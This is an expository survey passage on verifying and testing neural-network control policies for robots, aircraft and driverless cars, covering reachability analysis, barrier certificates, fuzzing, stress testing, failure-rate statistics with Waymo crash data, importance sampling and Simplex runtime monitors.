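The error can compound because each set is computed from the previous over-approximation. Suppose the robot is a distance y from the planned line and the policy corrects half of that distance at each step, so the next value is y − 0.5y. A robot that starts within 0.4 m of the line gets closer with every step. Simple interval arithmetic, however, treats y and the correction as independent. It adds an interval from −0.4 to 0.4 to one from −0.2 to 0.2 and gets −0.6 to 0.6. The interval grows by 50% at every step. By the fourth step it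 extends to 2 m, well past the stairwell, although the real robot would be within 2.5 cm of the line.

Practical tools use more elaborate sets that record how the quantities depend on each other. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four such tools handled 12 benchmarks. One of them, CORA, proved in about 3 seconds that a car with a neural-network cruise controller keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car in front starts to brake. It failed on a 40-second spacecraft-docking task because the computed set grew until it was useless, although the simulated runs looked stable. For a controller that balances a pole on a cart, CORA succeeded only after its developers reduced the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of the original, which left less than 3% of the starting states (0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026).

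The way a policy was trained can affect verification time more than its size does. CORA verified two controllers with the same architecture for a robot that must drive around an obstacle. It took 412 seconds to verify the one with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets of states instead of single states.

One benchmark, VerticalCAS, is a closed-loop relative of ACAS Xu that advises a pilot to climb or descend. The other aircraft is initially about 130 feet below, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. If the pilot always follows the advice with the middle of the allowed accelerations, CORA proves the property for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and finds violations for 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always chooses the worst acceleration, the property holds only at 19.5. The networks are the same in both cases,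 so whether the property holds at 22.5 feet per second depends on the assumption about the pilot. A violation does not mean a near-collision, since after ten seconds the aircraft are still 15 seconds from meeting horizontally.

### Policy predicate abstraction

Researchers in AI planning have developed a method that suits discrete actions. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes how Vinzent and colleagues group states by predicates, which are statements that are either true or false of a state. All states for which the same predicates are true form one abstract state. One abstract state leads to another if, in at least one state in the first, the policy chooses an action that can lead to a state in the second.

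Suppose a policy decides whether the delivery robot drives on, which uses 4 units of charge, or recharges to 10. Nothing else prevents it from driving with too little charge. With the predicates "charge at least 4" and "charge below 0", there are three abstract states:

1. **Charge of 4 or more.** The policy may drive or recharge, and the charge afterwards is never negative.
2. **Charge from 0 to just under 4.** A neural-network verifier proves that the policy never chooses to drive here. It always recharges, which leads back to a charge of 10.
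3. **Charge below 0.** No transition leads here, so a robot that starts with a full battery never runs out.

Ordinary predicate abstraction ignores the policy and would allow the robot to drive with a charge of 3, so it would report a possible failure. The check in the second abstract state avoids this report, and it concerns a single decision, which is the kind of claim step-wise verifiers handle.

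If the search reaches an unsafe abstract state, the result may be a false alarm, because the path may combine different states from the same group. Mazouni and colleagues add that the method needs a formal model of the task and access to the network's parameters, and people had to supply the predicates. Most of the speed improvements worked only for networks with ReLUs.

### Probabilistic model checking of policies

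Some policies choose their actions at random, for example going left with a probability of 30% and right with 70% in a given state. For these policies, the useful question is how probable a failure is.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, answer it by building a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of each possible next state. Their program starts in the initial state, asks the policy for its action probabilities, and adds every state that can follow. It then does the same for each new state. The probability of moving from s to s′ is

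P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to s′. If the policy goes left in 30% of cases and going left leads to a collision in 20% of those, this contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The model checker Storm then calculates the probability of ever reaching a failure.

The program only queries the network, so the network can be of any size. However, states and actions must be discrete, and the policy must have no memory of earlier states. State explosion also remains a problem.

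An earlier shortcut followed only the most probable action in each state. In a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, this gave a collision probability of 0, but when Gross and Spieker included all actions, the probability was 1. The property had no time limit, so even a small recurring risk could add up to certainty. The shortcut gave the right answers in two other games, but its results can't be relied on without doing the full calculation.

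A program cannot list continuous states one by one. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) group them into regions and compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of each action within a region. They prove that solving the resulting model gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps. For example, if a robot stays in one region unless it makes a fatal choice, and the policy's chance of making one is between 1% and 3% at each step, the bound for ten steps is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, though the true probability could be below 10%. When the bound is too high to be useful, their method splits the regions further, which takes more computation.

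### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

Reachability analysis follows a run step by step, so its guarantee ends where the calculation stops. A barrier certificate covers runs of any length. It is a function B that assigns a number to each state and satisfies three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(g(x, f(x))) ≤ 0.

The run starts in a state where B is at most 0, and no step can take it to a state where B is positive, so it never reaches an unsafe state. In continuous time, it is enough for the third condition to require that B is decreasing wherever it equals 0.

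In a variant of the stairwell corridor example, noise can still push the robot up to 0.1 m sideways per step, but the policy also corrects a fifth of its distance from the line. From distance y, the robot moves to distance 0.8y + d, where d lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A suitable barrier function is B(y) = |y| − 0.5. If the robot is within 0.5 m of the line, then after one step it is at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5 m away. A robot that starts within 0.5 m of the line therefore never reaches the stairwell at 1.5 m.

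The robot that did not correct its course had the same noise, but no barrier function exists for it because one of its possible runs ends at the stairwell. Both proofs cover only a single step, but showing that no step leaves a safe region is enough to prove that the robot avoids the stairwell, while bounding the error per step is not.

A barrier certificate shows only that a robot stays out of danger. A Lyapunov function V can show that a system approaches its target. It is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases at every step:

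V(g(x, f(x))) < V(x) for every x other than the target.

Suppose V and the system's behaviour are continuous, and these conditions hold throughout a bounded region of the form V(x) ≤ c. Then every run that starts in that region converges to the target. Without noise, V(y) = y² works for the corridor, because each step multiplies V by 0.8² = 0.64. With noise, V is guaranteed to decrease only when the robot is more than 0.5 m from the line, so the proof shows that the robot approaches the band within 0.5 m of the line, but not that it settles on the line.

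For simple systems, engineers can derive such functions by hand. For more complex ones, they often train a second neural network to act as B or V, and must then prove that this network satisfies the conditions. Marzari and colleagues observe that this shifts the verification work but does not remove it. Engineers can also use these functions during operation to block unsafe actions.

The competition included 80 checks concerning a Lyapunov function for a drone controller. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them, while no other tool solved more than nine. However, the checks represent the drone's motion with a small neural network trained to imitate the equations of a drone that moves in two dimensions. A proof about this learned model applies to the equations only if someone also bounds the difference between them.

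### Unknown dynamics and large robot policies

Marzari and colleagues identify this dependence on a known or accurately approximated environment as an open problem, because real robots face disturbances and changing conditions. One response is to prove the property for a range of environments. In the corridor, if noise can push the robot up to D metres per step, then by the same argument it stays within 5D of the line. The robot therefore stays clear of the stairwell as long as D is below 0.3 m, which someone still has to establish by measurement.

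Policies with memory add another difficulty because their decisions depend on an internal state that summarises what has happened so far. An over-approximation of these states usually includes some that no real history could produce, and these can cause false alarms.

Scale is the main obstacle to proving claims about whole runs. Marzari and colleagues write that this field lacks standard benchmarks. ARCH-COMP has now compared closed-loop tools eight times, but its benchmarks are small. Among the controllers whose size Sasaki and colleagues give, the largest has 512 hidden neurons.

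Robot policies that take camera images and spoken or written instructions are usually transformers with billions of parameters, over ten thousand times as many as the competition's vision transformers. Those had two or three layers and classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Marzari and colleagues explain that the attention mechanism in transformers does not fit methods designed for ReLUs, and that these models also work with histories of varying length. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) suggest that the complexity that makes such robots useful may also limit how confident anyone can be in them.

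The proofs for images cover very small sets of inputs, so larger computers would not solve the whole problem. For the vision transformers, each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its range. Another benchmark, for indoor robots, tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Some researchers avoid this restriction by putting a second network in front of the policy to generate the camera images. For an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, the inputs are then its position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. Several tools solved all 60 checks of this system in 2026. Such a proof covers a wide range of positions, but only for images the generator can produce, so it relies on real camera images being similar enough to the generated ones.

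An instruction in ordinary language is harder to express in terms of an input set X and an output condition Y. For ACAS Xu, X is a range for each of five numbers and Y is a condition on five scores. For a robot told to put a cup somewhere safe, an engineer would have to define mathematically which images show a cup and which movements would put it in an unsafe place.

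## What testing can establish

Testers can test a robot policy that is far too large to verify, because they only have to give it a task and watch what it does. Finding failures and estimating how often they happen require different tests. To find failures for developers to fix, testers look for situations where the policy is likely to go wrong. To estimate the failure rate, they need each kind of situation to be as common in the tests as it is in use.

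### Deciding whether a test passed

Every test needs an oracle, a means of deciding whether the behaviour was correct. Some failures are obvious, such as a robot falling down a stairwell. Other behaviour is harder to judge, a difficulty software engineers call the oracle problem. If a robot takes 367 steps to find the toilet in a house, for example, a tester would have to know the shortest route to judge whether that is too many, and working out that route may be as hard as the robot's own task.

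Metamorphic testing gets around it by comparing two runs. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing policies, defines a metamorphic relation for a program P as a rule of this form:

∀x, ∀y: r_in(x, y) ⟹ r_out(P(x), P(y))

A tester can check a planner by comparing its outputs on two inputs whose correct outputs must be related in a known way. For instance, an easier version of a task should not require more resources. Suppose a planner that is supposed to minimize battery use delivers a sample from A to B through C using 8 units of charge. The tester then adds a second route to the problem file. The old plan still works, so the optimal plan cannot now use more than 8 units. If the planner returns a plan that uses 12, it has a bug, and the tester has found it without knowing the optimal plan for either problem.

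Passing such a test proves little. A planner that adds the same pointless detour to every plan satisfies the relation too.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, applied this idea to four neural-network planners that search for objects in a simulated house, using camera images. They compared each run with a second run in which they had changed something that should not make an optimal route shorter. For each of four kinds of change they used 200 original and 200 changed cases. If the robot finished in fewer steps after the change, they counted a violation. Averaged over the four planners, the results were as follows:

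| Change in the second run | Violations |
|---|---|
| The robot first heads for a different object, for a quarter of the original number of steps | 34% |
| An unrelated action replaces the one halfway through | 20% |
| The camera has a narrower field of view | 37% |
| The house has different materials and lighting | 37% |

The overall average was 31.9%. The robot that took 367 steps to reach the toilet needed only 113 when it had to go somewhere else first. Another robot took 149 steps to find a bed, but only 44 when the light was dimmer.

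Each violation is good evidence that a shorter route existed, but the robot did not know where the object was, so a route that looks long in hindsight may have been a sensible way to search. Chance can also produce violations. If search length varied at random and the change had no effect, the second run would still be shorter in nearly half the pairs. The 37% for lighting is therefore weak evidence that lighting in particular misleads these planners. Repeating some runs without a change would show how much of the 37% is due to chance.

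### Searching for failures

Fuzzing, or fuzz testing, means running a program on a large number of automatically altered inputs to see whether any of them makes it fail. For a policy, the input is a starting situation, such as the positions of the other cars on a road. CureFuzz, a fuzzer that He, Yang and colleagues (2024) present in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, works like this:

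1. It runs the policy from a collection of starting situations and records the states that follow.
2. It gives each situation a score, which is higher if the states were unfamiliar or a crash seems likely.
3. It picks a situation, favouring high scores, alters it slightly and runs the policy again.
4. It scores the new situation and returns to step 3.

CureFuzz uses two small neural networks to measure how unfamiliar a state s is. T has random parameters that never change, and P learns to predict T's output on the states the fuzzer has visited. The error ‖T(s) − P(s)‖² is small for states like those P has often been trained on and large for new ones. CureFuzz uses this error to steer the fuzzer away from finding the same crash over and over.

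He et al. also used the crashes to repair the policies. CureFuzz then found 73% fewer faults in the repaired policies. Because they used CureFuzz both to find the crashes and to measure the improvement, the figure provides little evidence about faults that CureFuzz tends to miss.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) found that random testing is competitive with guided fuzzing on simple tasks. In complex simulations, random testing missed rare dangerous situations and guided fuzzers did better. Earlier studies had often left random testing out of their comparisons. *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz, 2022) reviewed 195 studies and found that many had no rigorous measure of how well their methods worked.

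Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it to find likely near-collisions for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. The search program controls everything around the system under test, such as sensor noise and the movements of other aircraft. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states its problem as

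maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E,

where each s is a state, each a is a disturbance that the search program chooses, and E is the set of failures. A reinforcement-learning program can solve this by trial and error. It needs a simulator but no knowledge of the system's code.

Suppose the delivery robot can hit a person in two ways. Its scanner misses a person in 1% of readings, and three misses in a row, which happen in one trip in a million, lead to a collision. In one trip in 100,000, someone runs out of a doorway too late for any robot to stop. Adaptive stress testing reports the doorway collision because it is ten times as likely, but engineers can do more to prevent the scanner failure. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the method tends to find unavoidable failures and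 to find the same types repeatedly. They found a wider range of failures by building knowledge of the task into the search. For the delivery robot, a tester could reward only collisions in which the robot had time to stop.

Most demonstrations of these searches used simple academic driving programs, but *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied adaptive stress testing and a related method to a commercial self-driving truck system. Both methods found failures in simulation where ordinary random testing had found none.

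Fuzzing and adaptive stress testing don't give a failure rate. If a fuzzer causes 300 crashes in 1,000 runs, the 30% depends on how the fuzzer chose its runs, and a better fuzzer would raise it without any change in the policy. Adaptive stress testing returns a path to failure, but the probability of that path is only a lower limit on the failure rate, which is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that end in failure. There may be millions of them. A search that finds no failures doesn't give an upper limit unless we know how much it could have missed.

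### The zero-failure calculation

To estimate a failure rate, testers draw their trials from the conditions of use. Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is at most 5%, a system that fails with probability p or more would rarely get through all n trials. After n successes, testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p. They need

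n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p,

because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

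That is the most favourable case; after one death, supporting the same claim takes about 435 million miles. A fleet that is twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so it would probably fail the test. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, since (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the hundred cars.

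Testing for common failures takes far less driving. Police reports record about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would show a lower rate.

### One failure in a billion hours

For systems whose failure could bring down an airliner, engineers often aim for no more than one failure in a billion hours. By the same formula, showing this takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running at the same time.

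Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot feasibly establish the reliability such software needs, even if several teams each write their own version of the program. Suppose a system has three versions and fails only if all three fail in the same hour. If each version fails once in 1,000 hours and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion hours, and testers can check each version in about 3,000 hours. But different programmers often make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. To show that the versions fail independently, testers would have to run all three together for billions of hours, as they would to test a single program for the same failure rate.

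Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), partly by asking what a record without failures allows us to predict. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at first, then after t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. To have a 99% chance of getting through the next 1,000 hours, it must already have run for 99,000 without a failure. Testing can therefore support modest reliability claims well, but a claim about a billion hours has to depend almost entirely on other evidence.

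### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, the software does not change, and the test conditions match the conditions of use.

Suppose the delivery robot makes 3,000 successful trips in one dry week. The formula gives a failure probability below 0.1%. But if the robot's main weakness is skidding on wet floors, those trips could not have revealed it, because the floors were dry all week. In general, if trips come in groups of 100 that all succeed or all fail together, testers need 100 times as many trips to support the same bound. Remote Agent's developers had this problem, since the race condition that deadlocked it in flight had occurred thousands of times on the ground without harm. Similarly, repeated runs of a software agent on one task measure its consistency on that task but provide little information about other tasks.

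Strictly, the count should start again whenever the software changes. Waymo's driverless fleet was covering over 4 million miles a week, according to the company's post on its 170-million-mile update, and at that rate would need well over a year to drive 275 million. A company that counts miles from older releases assumes the new one is no worse. Jang (2026) argues in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that insurers should treat each release as an abrupt change in risk, unlike the slow change in a population of human drivers.

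Driving conditions also vary. In Waymo's safety data, human drivers' injury crash rate ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so even for people, a good record in one city doesn't reliably predict a good record in another. A record from city streets also leaves out faults that appear only on freeways. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites.

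### Using earlier evidence

The zero-failure formula does not account for anything engineers knew before the test. Bayesian statisticians argue that earlier evidence, such as a proof, a careful design or a good record in similar systems, should count and that it reduces the testing needed.

Suppose that engineers are already 90% sure that a system practically never fails, and allow a 10% chance that it fails with probability p or more. They want to reduce the 10% to 5%. By Bayes' rule, after n successes the probability of the bad case is at most

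0.1(1 − p)ⁿ / (0.1(1 − p)ⁿ + 0.9).

This falls to 5% when n is about 0.75 / p, a quarter of the 3 / p needed without prior evidence. For the human death rate, that is about 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

The saving depends on the starting figures. If the good case means a failure rate of half of p instead of practically zero, n doubles. Engineers who start at 95% need no testing, while those who start at 50% save almost nothing, so someone has to justify the 90%. Earlier versions and similar fleets can provide real evidence for a rate like the human death rate. Nobody has enough experience with similar software to do the same for one failure in a billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini objected that the conclusion would then only repeat the initial belief.

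Jang's insurance model gives an idea of how much a city's own data should count in estimating its risk. The estimate is a weighted average, with weight Z on the city's record and 1 − Z on the average of all the cities. The more a city's cars have driven, the closer Z is to 1. Using 648 Waymo crashes and about 116 million miles in four cities, Jang found Z between 0.12 and 0.46, so more than half the weight in every city's estimate was on the average of all the cities. The model is a preprint by a single author, and four cities are too few to test its method of deciding which cities resemble each other. Jang calculates that such a test would need about twelve.

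### Waymo's crash record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, 200 million by February 2026, and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026.

Most of the published analyses come from Waymo. Its researchers Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues compared the company's first 56.7 million miles with human driving in a peer-reviewed study. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer crashes at intersections, 92% fewer with pedestrians, and 82% fewer with cyclists and motorcyclists. In its own updates, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths through December 2025 and 95% fewer through June 2026. The 95% figure corresponds to about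 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

For crashes with any injury, the reduction was 82%. Waymo's figures for the main crash types to June 2026 are:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
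| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

These counts include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault, which probably explains the smaller reduction for rear-end crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the crash reports of all driverless operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they ran into another vehicle. Abrupt braking by driverless cars could explain part of this difference.

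Waymo adjusts the human crash figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and for injury crashes that people never report to the police. These adjustments are reasonable, but they affect the result and Waymo chose them, so analyses by others are valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, published one in July 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo's cars drove few miles, the rate was 4% higher.

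The comparison depends on which crashes count. Driverless operators have to report even minor scrapes, so the IIHS researchers judged for each crash whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes from all companies. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). If the researchers had kept twice as many Waymo crashes, the reduction would have been 37% rather than 68%. Jang applied a broader criterion to the same kind of reports and kept 26.8% where IIHS kept 21.6%. If that difference held for Waymo, the reduction would still be about 61%.

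IIHS analysed the data independently, but the crash reports come from the companies, and Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Other operators don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. A third analysis, by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, used insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. It found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

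Together, these analyses are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers in the same cities. They do not rule out specific faults, such as the one that led to the school-bus recall, which had caused no known collision.

Much less is known about Waymo's death rate. Its total mileage is now close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths. Federal reports for June 2025 to May 2026 include one death, that of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025 and fell onto the road, where a hit-and-run driver struck him. Regardless of fault, one death in 271.3 million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate up to about 1.75 per 100 million miles. That limit is above the national human rate of 1.09, so the record cannot yet show that Waymo's rate is lower.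 The national rate is also a poor benchmark, because it includes rural roads, freeways and motorcycles.

The 95% reduction in serious crashes makes a lower death rate likely, if Waymo's serious crashes are fatal as often as those of human drivers. Waymo has about three serious crashes on record, which is too few to check this yet.

### Estimating rare failures in simulation

Simulated miles are easy to produce, but plain random simulation is still too slow for measuring rare failures. To estimate a failure probability to within about 10%, testers need to observe roughly 100 failures. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the resulting rule that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ takes 10ʳ⁺² runs. The delivery robot's scanner misses a person three times in a row on one trip in a million, so measuring that collision rate would take about 100 million simulated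 trips.

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of run x in normal use and q(x) its probability in the altered simulator. The estimate from n altered runs is

(1/n) · Σ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that fail.

A run that is ten times as likely in the altered simulator as in normal use counts a tenth as much toward the estimated failure probability. On average, the estimate equals the true probability, as long as the altered simulator can produce every failure that can happen in normal use.

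For the robot, a tester could raise the chance of a missed reading from 1% to 50%. Three misses in a row, which cause a collision, then happen in one run in eight. Each collision gets the weight (0.01 / 0.5)³ = 0.000008 to correct for the raised chance. In 700 runs there are about 88 collisions, so the estimated collision probability is 88 × 0.000008 / 700, or about one in a million. These 700 runs give roughly the same 10% precision as 100 million ordinary ones.

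If the altered simulator does not make some way of failing more common, the method can underestimate the failure rate without any sign of error in the results. The tester did not change how often someone runs out of a doorway, which still happens on one trip in 100,000. This will almost certainly not happen in 700 runs, so the tester will report a collision rate of one in a million when the true rate is 11 in a million. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

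Programs that adjust the altered simulator automatically can make the same mistake. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses a small test problem with three regions of failure, one of which such programs easily overlook. The researchers could check the answer with 100 million ordinary samples, which would be impossible with a slow simulator of a real car. Some newer methods, such as the one in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), give error bounds that hold for a limited number of samples.

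Directed searches are useful for estimation here. Adaptive stress testing would have found the runner in the doorway, and the tester could then have made runners more common in the altered simulator too.

### Whether the simulator is right

Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate in a simulator applies to the real system only if the simulator resembles reality. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, address both the estimate and the gap between simulator and reality. They train a policy in simulation and run it in randomly drawn scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a series of disturbances. If any scenario leads to a violation, they add it to the training set, retrain the policy and test again. If none does, they issue a statistical certificate that, with confidence of at least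 1 − δ, the probability of a violation is at most ε.

This is the zero-failure calculation with δ in place of 0.05 and ε in place of p. For δ = 5% and ε = 1%, the test requires 299 scenarios without a violation. Anyone who repeats the test after each retraining has to allow for the extra chances of passing by luck. If 20 successive versions are all slightly too dangerous and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

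For a small simulated drone, Curcio and colleagues could certify a region of starting states 224 times as large in this way as they could mathematically. They then flew a real drone and balanced a real pole on a cart, with and without extra disturbances. Their policies did better than the alternatives, and policies with larger certified regions transferred better to the hardware. These results are encouraging, but the hardware trials are demonstrations, and the probability ε still refers to the simulated scenarios. The real drone's failure probability could be higher.

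How much higher the real collision rate is depends on details that are hard to check. The delivery robot's simulated rate of one collision in a million approaches assumes that the scanner's misses are independent. If dust in the corridor blinds the scanner for the whole approach in one trip in 10,000, the real collision rate from missed readings is about 100 times the simulated one. Engineers can confirm the 1% miss rate to within a tenth of its value with about 10,000 real readings, which a robot can collect in an afternoon. Confirming directly that three misses in a row happen only once in a million approaches would take about 100 million real approaches.

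The low rate for Butler and Finelli's three program versions has the same weakness, because it too comes from multiplying probabilities that may not be independent. Engineers can test particular shared causes of failure, for example by blowing dust in front of the scanner, but only the causes they have thought of.

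## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

Tests and simulations can estimate how often a planner fails, but they cannot stop a failure during operation. Runtime assurance can add this protection. Engineers verify a monitor, a rule for switching control, and a simple fallback such as braking to a stop, but leave the complex planner unverified.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known design, Simplex, in the 1990s. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its components. A high-performance controller does the task and needs no guarantees, so it can be a planner, a neural network or a person. A high-assurance controller, the fallback, keeps the system safe but may do the task badly or not at all. A decision module chooses between them.

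Let g(x, a) again be the next state when the system takes action a in state x, and let R be the set of recoverable states. The decision module repeats these steps:

1. It receives the planner's proposed action a.
2. It predicts the next state, g(x, a).
3. If that state is in R, it passes a on to the motors.
4. Otherwise it passes on the fallback's action.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if it meets all the safety constraints and the fallback controller, starting from that state, keeps the system in recoverable states forever. A state can therefore meet the constraints without being recoverable. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

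A system that starts in R stays in R, because at every step either the predicted next state is in R or the fallback acts, and the fallback keeps the system in R. This holds for any planner, even one that picks actions at random, provided the decision module switches to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system safe.

### How early a car must brake

Suppose a driverless car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s². The car needs v²/(2b) = 20²/10 = 40 m to stop, where v is its speed and b is its braking deceleration.

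The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds. At constant speed the car covers 2 m between checks, so the planner may keep control only if the obstacle is at least 42 m away. If the limit were set at 40 m, ignoring the interval between checks, a car 40.5 m from the obstacle would pass one check, be 38.5 m away at the next, and hit the obstacle at almost 4 m/s despite full braking.

If the planner may also accelerate at up to 3 m/s², the car can reach 20.3 m/s before the next check. It covers 2.015 m in that time and then needs 41.2 m to stop, so the limit rises to about 43.2 m. In general, with checking interval T and maximum acceleration a, the planner may keep control only if

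distance ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b.

A monitor that reads the planner's next command can use the requested acceleration in its calculations, while one that reads only the car's speed has to assume the worst-case acceleration.

The limit also depends on the brakes and the road. Brakes that take 0.3 seconds to respond add another 6 m. If a wet road halves the deceleration, braking alone takes 80 m, so a monitor set for 42 m switches far too late.

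### Finding the recoverable states

One formula gives the car's recoverable states. For a system with many interacting variables, calculating the recoverable states in advance may be impossible, or may yield only a small part of the true set. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback during operation. Before accepting an action, it predicts the next state and the states that would follow if the fallback then took over. It accepts the action if all these states are safe and the last one belongs to a small set already known to be safe, such as standing still in a free space. Hobbs and colleagues note that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise.

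Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback controller. The fallback generates a recovery plan at each step, and the monitor checks it and stores the latest plan that passed. If the next plan fails, the system carries out the stored one. In a simulated group of F-16 aircraft, this prevented collisions even though the neural networks in control sometimes issued unsafe commands.

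### Correcting an action with a barrier condition

A Simplex monitor lets the planner drive normally until the limit and then brakes hard. A safety filter makes smaller corrections earlier. It uses a barrier function, like the one used to prove the corridor robot safe, but checks the condition for each proposed action while the system runs.

For the car, let h be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

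h = d − v²/10,

where d is the distance to the obstacle. The car is recoverable while h is at least 0. (The sign is the reverse of the earlier function B, which was positive in unsafe states.) The filter permits an acceleration a only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

This condition lets h shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches 0, so that it never becomes negative. The constant α sets how gradual the intervention is. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes a ≤ 5(h/v − 1), which gives these limits at 20 m/s:

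| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

If the planner commands 1 m/s² at 50 m, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead. When there are several controls, such as steering and braking, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the planner's. Full braking always meets the condition in this example, so a permitted command always exists. The formula assumes continuous correction, so a filter that acts every 0.1 seconds needs a margin.

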